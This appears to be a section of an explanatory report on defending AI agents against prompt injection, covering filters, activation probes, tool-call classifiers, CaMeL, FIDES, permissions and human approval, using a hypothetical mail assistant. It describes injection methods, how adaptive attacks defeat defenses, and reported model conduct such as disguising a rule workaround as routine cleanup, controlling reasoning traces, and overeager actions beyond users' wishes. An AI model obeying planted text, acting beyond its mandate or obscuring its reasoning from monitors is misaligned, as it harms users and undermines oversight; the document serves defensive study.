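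Because real attacks are rare, a monitor can raise many false alarms for each attack it catches. Version B of the mail assistant reads 200 items a day, so at an invented rate of 1 poisoned item in 10,000, it receives one every 50 days on average. Over those 50 days, the stricter judge would raise about 1,890 false alarms and have a 93% chance of catching the poisoned item. The more lenient judge would raise about 140 and have an 11% chance.

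OpenAI says that filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The contractor's paragraph describes its request as routine verification, and a filter can't check from the delivery schedule alone whether the firm agreed to this. David C is particularly wary of blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

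### Can a filter recognize forged reasoning?

A harness can easily strip the tags from forged reasoning, but attacks without tags still worked in the experiments by Illendula and colleagues. A filter would therefore have to recognize the style of the forged reasoning.

An attacker could try to evade a filter for forged reasoning by rewriting the reasoning in ordinary prose, but Ye and colleagues found that this removes most of its effect. Changing only the pronouns weakened it little, so the filter would have to catch such variants too.

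It would also have to avoid flagging ordinary writing. A colleague working through a scheduling problem in an email may write short, tentative sentences much like a model's. Because the leading providers hide their models' traces, an outside company has few real examples from which to build a filter. The providers have plenty, so they are better placed to try. Without a measured false-alarm rate on ordinary office mail, style screening is plausible but not an established defense.

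OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports more progress through training, with the success rate of "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, a form of direct injection, falling from more than 95% on GPT-5.1 to less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. A rate just under 10% would still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

### Watching activations

A probe on the model's hidden states adds little computation because it reuses calculations that the model makes anyway. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 53.1% of indirect injections with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. LlamaGuard caught about half as many, with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%. The probe's results come from datasets left out of its training, which is a harder and more realistic test than holding back a few examples from each dataset.

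Probes can still learn the wrong thing. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) notes that earlier probes for agents reached an AUROC of 0.93–0.98, close to a perfect ranking of attacks above harmless moments. But a probe learns whatever separates the attacks from the harmless examples in its training data. If the attacks tended to come in longer conversations, for instance, the probe might respond to length and raise alarms on long, harmless ones. The paper treats a probe as a first filter that blocks nothing itself, so each false alarm triggers one more check by a second system. How much useful work is lost then depends mostly on how often that second check is wrong.

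Running such a probe requires access to the model's internals, so the mail assistant's developer would depend on the provider if the model were closed. It is also unclear how well probes detect attacks designed to evade them. Gupta and Tembey tested some revised attacks, but the attacker revised them based only on whether the model obeyed, without seeing the detector's scores.

### Checking tool calls before they run

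A monitor can also judge what the agent is about to do and ignore the planted text. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a monitor for the company's coding agent. Previously, the agent asked users for permission before running commands or changing files, and they approved 93% of the requests.

Auto mode's probe adds a warning to any tool result that looks like an attack. Its classifier, which checks proposed actions, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the tool results. The planted text therefore can't influence the classifier directly, and a hijacked agent can't use its reasoning to argue for approval. In the mail assistant's case, the classifier would receive a request for a weekly summary, followed by a call that sends price negotiations to a stranger. The mismatch would be clear without the contractor's paragraph.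 Ying and colleagues withhold the outside text from their checking model for the same reason.

The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs toward blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. Anthropic measured both stages:

| | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real ones | Overeager actions missed, of 52 real ones | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 synthetic ones |
|---|---|---|---|
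| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The sample had only 52 overeager actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted without any attacker's help, so the true miss rate for these could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, because the agent can look for another route. The system stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

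Neither set of dangerous actions came from real injections, so these figures don't measure the share of injections that auto mode stops. The classifier also doesn't check some actions, including edits to files inside the project. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic did, partly because of those unchecked edits. A wrong delivery date in the mail assistant's summary would also be hard for the classifier to catch, because the manager asked for the summary to be saved.

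### The limits of reading the reasoning trace

The reasoning trace could include the reason for a tool call, which the call itself doesn't. If the model wrote that it was changing the delivery date because the contractor's file told it to, a monitor could catch the attack. But the developer of the mail assistant may never see the trace. OpenAI doesn't disclose its models' full traces to outside users. Its own automated attacker benefits from reading them, so withholding them does make it harder for outsiders to improve their attacks, but it also means that only the provider can monitor the full trace.

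Even the provider may find little sign of an injection in the model's reasoning. In Jia and colleagues' study, an agent changed a password without mentioning a password in the first half of its reasoning.

Newer models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", meaning that a second model is less able to work out what Astra did. The system card attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning traces, some of them empty or nearly so. The gap mostly closed when the researchers compared longer traces, but in a few tests Astra still gave a plausible reason for its answer that left out what had influenced it. In coding tasks, it sometimes described a way around a rule as routine code cleanup, which a monitor can easily misread.

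Astra can also control what it writes in its trace. When a user in one test told it not to think about the question, Astra filled its trace with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it obeyed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those instructions came from users, so the results don't show that text planted in a document could control the trace too. If it could, an attacker could ask for an innocent-looking trace as well as a harmful action.

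OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be limited to tasks it can do without writing out the steps, but forwarding a file is probably one of them. When OpenAI told Astra to commit sabotage and hide it, monitors that also saw the model's actions did much better, and the most sensitive monitor with the full record missed almost nothing. OpenAI now runs this kind of full monitoring whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. The monitoring is meant to catch the model's own misbehavior, and the tests didn't measure how well it catches injections.

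### What happens when attackers adapt

Many defenses do very well in tests until someone designs an attack specifically for them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses, including two (RPO and Circuit Breakers) that target only jailbreaks. They ran automated attacks in a loop of proposing text, scoring the result and revising, and held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

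| Defense | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, sandwiching | Changes to the prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| RPO | An optimized warning in the prompt | – | 96–98% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training on known attacks | 2% | 96% |
| StruQ, Circuit Breakers | Training on known attacks | – | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | – | Above 90% |
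| PIGuard | Filter | – | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret | Near zero | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and compares tool calls | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defense |

A dash in the table means that the paper's main text gives no separate rate, but it says that the originally reported rates were near zero for most of the 12. Some rates in the table differ from those in Willison's summary of the paper, apparently because the paper reports more than one setup.

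The failures follow from how the defenses work. Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, so a successful attack presented the harmful action as a required step in that task. The filters looked for text that resembled an attack, but successful injections often resembled company policy. Training on a fixed collection of attacks taught the models to resist those attacks, but not necessarily others.

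The study's attackers had advantages that the contractor lacks. Those attacking filters saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt, and Nasr and colleagues allowed a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computing that would take. A real attacker could still recreate some of these conditions by downloading an openly available filter and practicing on it. The researchers grant that filters can block unsophisticated attacks, but they conclude that an experiment can only show that a defense is broken, never that it is secure.

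### How defenders have responded

The paper did identify one promising kind of training, in which the model keeps facing new attacks as it learns. Guo and colleagues' training works this way, and Nasr also co-wrote that study. OpenAI has since done the same on a far larger scale. It trained GPT-Red, a model that writes injections, alongside a group of models that defended against it. GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting and still finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

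In 2025, people were still better attackers than automated search. On a shared subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, people eventually succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a copy of the public injection competition, while human participants did so in 13%. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red also got the AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut prices and cancel another customer's order.

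OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, and the model then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI says the training left the model's general abilities unaffected and didn't make it refuse legitimate requests. The 0.05% is a poor guide to how the model handles other attackers, because it had trained against GPT-Red. On Gray Swan's separate collection of indirect injections, attackers with 15 attempts had a 27.0% chance of success against the same model. Against the later GPT-6 Astra, which had more of this training, their chance was 8.5%. So the training also helps against attacks from other sources, but less than it does against GPT-Red's.

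Anthropic has relied more on combining defenses. After internal and outside testing, it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode would become standard on most plans from August 14, 2026. In auto mode, an injection has to get past the probe, get the model to follow it, and produce an action that the classifier accepts. These layers multiply the attacker's difficulty only if they fail for different reasons. A harmful action that looks like a normal part of the user's task could defeat all three.

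### Can anyone solve the problem?

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams against people. The same month, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar view from Ariel Fogel, who works for a security company and contributes to OWASP, which publishes widely used security guidance. Fogel blames the way models process everything as one sequence of tokens.

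Developers sound more confident. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying of the system, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". OpenAI reports that Astra resists nearly all the indirect attacks in its internal test.

Much of this disagreement comes from the two sides answering different questions. OpenAI's warning and the comments by David C and Fogel are about guarantees against attacks that nobody has invented yet, while the success rates measure how a particular model and set of safeguards performed against a particular collection of attacks. OpenAI can therefore hold both positions without contradiction. Wu's remark goes further than a success rate can support. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that auto mode stopped every attack in a commissioned test of 72 scenarios, yet a new attack published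 in August 2026 worked in three or four out of five runs.

The pessimists haven't proved a solution impossible either. Edelman and colleagues showed that even a very small transformer can identify the role of any piece of text from its markers, so a single stream of tokens doesn't by itself prevent a model from distinguishing who wrote what. Developers don't have a training method that reliably produces this ability, or a way to verify that the training worked.

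An improvement like Astra's over GPT-5.6 Sol is worthwhile for the firm and may send an opportunistic attacker elsewhere, but it is not enough if one leak of the price negotiations would be ruinous. David C advises developers to treat the remaining risk as permanent, and to consider whether a system that can't tolerate it should use a language model.

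## What limits the damage when the model is fooled?

Even if the mail assistant sometimes obeys the contractor, the firm can limit the damage. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company's software caps the refunds. The firm can likewise set the mail assistant's limits in ordinary software outside the model, where planted text can't change them.

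### Planning before reading

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". It builds on Willison's own earlier proposal, the dual LLM pattern, and has three parts:

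- The planner is a model that sees the user's request and the tool descriptions but no outside text. It writes the whole task as a short program.
- The quarantined model reads outside text and returns values such as a summary or a date. It has no tools.
- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program, calls the tools and records where each value came from. Before each call, it checks the developer's security policies, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as Python functions.

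Suppose the manager asks the assistant to summarize the week's mail and files, email the summary to the finance director, and send a copy to the delivery coordinator listed in the schedule. The contractor has planted the usual paragraph and also replaced the coordinator's address. The firm's policy allows private text to go only to people who can already read it or whom the manager named.

| Step in the program | Where the values come from | Result |
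|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the week's mail | Private mail, some of it from outsiders | Runs |
| 2. Open the changed files | Shared folder, including the contractor's schedule | Runs |
| 3. Have the quarantined model summarize both | Steps 1 and 2 | Runs |
| 4. Email the summary to the finance director | Text from step 3, recipient from the manager | Runs |
| 5. Have the quarantined model find the coordinator's address | The contractor's schedule | Runs |
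| 6. Email the summary to that address | Private text from step 3, recipient from the contractor | **Blocked** |

The quarantined model reads the planted paragraph at step 3 and may obey it, but it can only return text, and the program has no step that sends the negotiations to an outsider. Only the user's request and other trusted information determine which tool calls the agent can make, a property that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity.

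The false address is a different attack because it changes a value but not the steps. Without the policy check, the interpreter would send the email. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of an attack that CaMeL's tracking can block. But the interpreter would also block step 6 if the address were genuine, so this protection prevents some of the firm's legitimate work.

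### What CaMeL costs

An agent that plans before it reads can't add a step when it finds something unexpected. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared agents with and without CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which one agent delegated work to four others. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the failures the researchers examined happened because the agent committed to a plan too early.

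They ran CaMeL without security policies, so these figures don't include the effect of the policies on calls like step 6. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning the policies on halved CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In a separate test on all of AgentDojo, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's released code to run the test, which may explain some of its failures.

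### Extending CaMeL

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted request to email the data to an outside address as well. The coordinating agent put the summary, including the planted request, into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated those instructions as coming from its user and added the email to its plan.

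Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter keeps all tool results out of the instructions. On a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defense, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without a defense, so the zero is weak evidence of protection against stronger attacks.

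Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect this way, because the planner must prepare for pages it hasn't seen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write alternatives in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. The plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks.

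Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. Suppose a program changes a variable only if the firm's lowest acceptable price is below $100. If the price is higher, the variable stays the same and CaMeL leaves it marked as public, even though its value now reveals something about the price. A later step could use that variable to decide whether to send an email. The contractor doesn't write the program, so this leak can happen only if the program already has this structure. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a language whose tracking they showed to be sound with machine-checked proofs. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

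### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's record of where values came from is a form of information-flow control, in which software attaches labels to data and carries them along as it combines the data. At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called FIDES around such labels. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it. If the agent derives z from x and y, then z is trusted only if both x and y are, and:

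readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the manager and the finance director may read both the price negotiations and the delivery schedule, while a buyer may read only the negotiations and the contractor only the schedule. A summary of both may then be read only by the manager and the finance director. FIDES could email it to the finance director but not to the contractor, whatever text the schedule contained.

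A second policy allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. FIDES keeps that influence out by replacing untrusted text with a variable name before the text reaches the planner. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or a quarantined model without reading its contents.

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one step at a time and can look inside a variable. Looking inside makes its whole context untrusted, and the policy then blocks later actions with consequences. A narrower option is to have the quarantined model answer only yes or no to a fixed question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A developer can let the planner act on that answer, because a single yes or no can't contain an instruction.

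Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, leaving out the yes-or-no feature. They counted no successful attacks with policies on, compared with 152 without a defense. The table shows the share of user tasks completed when nobody was attacking. Its last column gives the share of tasks in which the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads.

| Tasks | No defense | Policies on a simple agent | FIDES with policies | Next step depends on the data |
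|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Average completion across the four suites fell from 84% to 50%. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with the reasoning model o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

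The security result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A developer doesn't know in advance which types of data future attacks will use, and a wrong label could let an attack through.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that these comparisons are unfair to FIDES because the undefended agent acts freely in the test, while in real use a person would have to approve its risky actions. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a simple agent that had to ask for approval before each risky action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing to ask. FIDES completed 50.1% without approval, and Prudentia, an extension that tells the planner about the labels and policies in advance, completed 59.1%.

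### Two out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that developers can apply before building anything. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. The rule is partly based on Willison's lethal trifecta but is broader, because C covers deleting a file or making a payment as well as leaking data.

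Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant, and the developer has much the same options as for breaking the lethal trifecta. To limit C, for example, the developer could let the assistant email only trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

An agent's combination of capabilities may also change partway through a task. It could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files. Planted text from the web might still influence it, but it could no longer send the files out.

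The rule works only if the developer knows what the agent can reach. Cline's issue-sorting agent might have seemed to lack B, until an attacker used its shared cache to reach the publishing keys.

### Ordinary controls

Most developers won't rebuild their agents around CaMeL or FIDES, but they can use controls that security teams already know.

The first way to limit the damage is to give the agent narrow permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorized to do there. To write the Friday summary, the agent needs permission to read mail, but not to delete it or change the manager's password. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, narrow credentials stopped every request beyond the user's task, but they were based on an exact list of permitted actions, which few real developers would have.

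Credentials can also expire when the task ends. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) suggests granting permissions only when a task requires them and revoking them immediately afterward, but notes that this makes recurring tasks less convenient. Expiry gives an attacker less time to use a stolen credential, but it does little to stop a hijacked agent from misusing its credentials during the task.

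Sandboxing runs the agent's code where it can't reach the rest of the computer. When planted text got some agents to install malware, sandboxing would have left that malware less to steal. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Limits on outgoing connections make data theft harder, though EchoLeak and the attack on Claude Cowork both sent data through approved services. Link checking helps against theft through web addresses but not through email.

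Other controls reduce the harm after an attack works. A shared folder that keeps old versions lets the manager restore a deleted schedule, and a short delay before email leaves the firm gives someone time to cancel it. A log of every tool call can show what happened, as long as the agent can't edit the log and somebody reads it.

### Do people catch what they approve?

Human approval can in principle stop any harmful action, but people get used to clicking yes. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

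In a controlled test, Anthropic had a vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Only six of the commands that testers blocked would have gotten past the classifier, so combining the two would have raised the block rate only to 89.6%.

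Anthropic sells the classifier and designed the study to compare it with manual review. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes did no harm, and people may be more careful with their own code. Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

In the earlier example, the manager in version B of the mail assistant stopped nine out of ten attacks, so the expected loss was $29.20 a year. If the manager caught only 13.6%, it would be about $252. Reviewing an email draft differs from reviewing a shell command, so the true figure could be quite different, but nine out of ten now looks optimistic.

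Many users never see the tool calls. Lee and colleagues found that an agent's final reply often doesn't mention a successful attack, so users have little to alert them. They measured what the replies contained but didn't test whether people noticed anything wrong or how often suspicious users would investigate. Even an approval window can hide important details, as Cursor's did when it cut off the arguments containing a private key. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some kinds of approval may create only the "illusion of oversight".

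Asking users for fewer, broader decisions might work better. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some rejections may have had nothing to do with safety, but the users evidently read the plans. Prudentia reduces the number of decisions by letting the user endorse a piece of untrusted data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But the manager, who never noticed the contractor's paragraph, might endorse the schedule after checking only the delivery dates, which would give the planted instructions the manager's authority.

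### What still gets through

None of these designs ensures that the summary is true. The contractor can still plant text that makes the quarantined model leave out the missed deadlines, and the interpreter will deliver the result to the right person. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. They suggest requiring trusted arguments where this matters, but a summary of outsiders' mail can never meet that requirement. Their count of zero successful attacks also excludes attacks that changed only text, without altering the agent's actions or leaking data, so it doesn't cover the contractor's simplest attack.

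An attacker can also influence which of several permitted actions an agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan already included closing such notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's site. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) confirms that planning from trusted text alone doesn't prevent this and presents a defense that checks values and limits permissions separately for each branch.

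The mail assistant would face the same problem if the manager asked it to pay the contractor's invoice only if a delivery was on time. The contractor could plant a false date and get paid. Restricting the quarantined model to yes or no would not help, because the payment depends entirely on that answer. The firm would have to take the delivery date from a source the contractor can't edit, such as the warehouse's records.

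Tasks are hardest to protect when the user wants the agent to do whatever a document says. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) grouped user requests by whether they stated the action and every detail, left some details to the document, or left the action itself to the document. Attacks succeeded far more often in the last group. The attacker revised its text based only on whether earlier attempts had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, five defenses had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but the revised attacks got past all of them except Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls to ones that fit the user's request. This kind of limit needs a clear request, though, and a manager who only tells the agent to follow the checklist hasn't said which actions the task requires.

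### Do useful agents need all three properties?

An assistant that reads mail, knows the firm's business and replies to people is useful because it combines untrusted text, private data and the power to act. A rule against combining all three might seem to forbid such an assistant. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit within the rule, such as a background process that can't keep stopping for approval.

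But an agent can have all three properties without giving them all to one model at once. With CaMeL, the mail assistant still reads private mail, opens the contractor's file and sends email, but no single model both reads the contractor's text and chooses the next action. This is enough for many tasks. Costa and colleagues classify only about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as ones where the right sequence of actions depends on the data. On WASP's web tasks, which asked the agent only to comment or upvote, Prudentia blocked every attack without asking for any approvals and completed at least as many tasks as an undefended agent.

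Benchmark tasks probably make this look easier than it is. Ma and colleagues argue that people usually leave details to the agent, and the FIDES results show how much work a strict policy can block. The objection therefore holds for an assistant told to handle whatever arrives in the inbox, which would either need frequent approvals or run a real risk of theft. It is much weaker for the Friday summary, where the manager can name the sources and the recipient in advance.

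The table shows how each control affects the loss formula, in which q is the share of items that attackers have poisoned, c is the chance that an agent completes the attack once it obeys, and L is the loss. Training and filters are meant to lower o, the chance that a model obeys, but none of the controls in the table has this as its main effect.

| Control | Factor it mainly lowers | What it leaves |
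|---|---|---|
| Reading only trusted sources | q | Attacks through a trusted sender's stolen account |
| Planning before reading (CaMeL) | c | False values and branch steering |
| Labels and policies (FIDES) | c | Wrong labels, and harm within permitted actions |
| Narrow permissions | c and L | Misuse of the permissions that remain |
| Short-lived credentials | L | Harm before the credential expires |
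| Isolated execution | c and L | Harm through anything the sandbox shares |
| Limits on outgoing connections | c, for theft | Leaks through approved services |
| Reversible actions | L | Disclosures, which nobody can undo |
| Logs | L, if someone reads them | Harm before anyone notices |
| Human approval | c | Most dangerous commands, in Anthropic's test |
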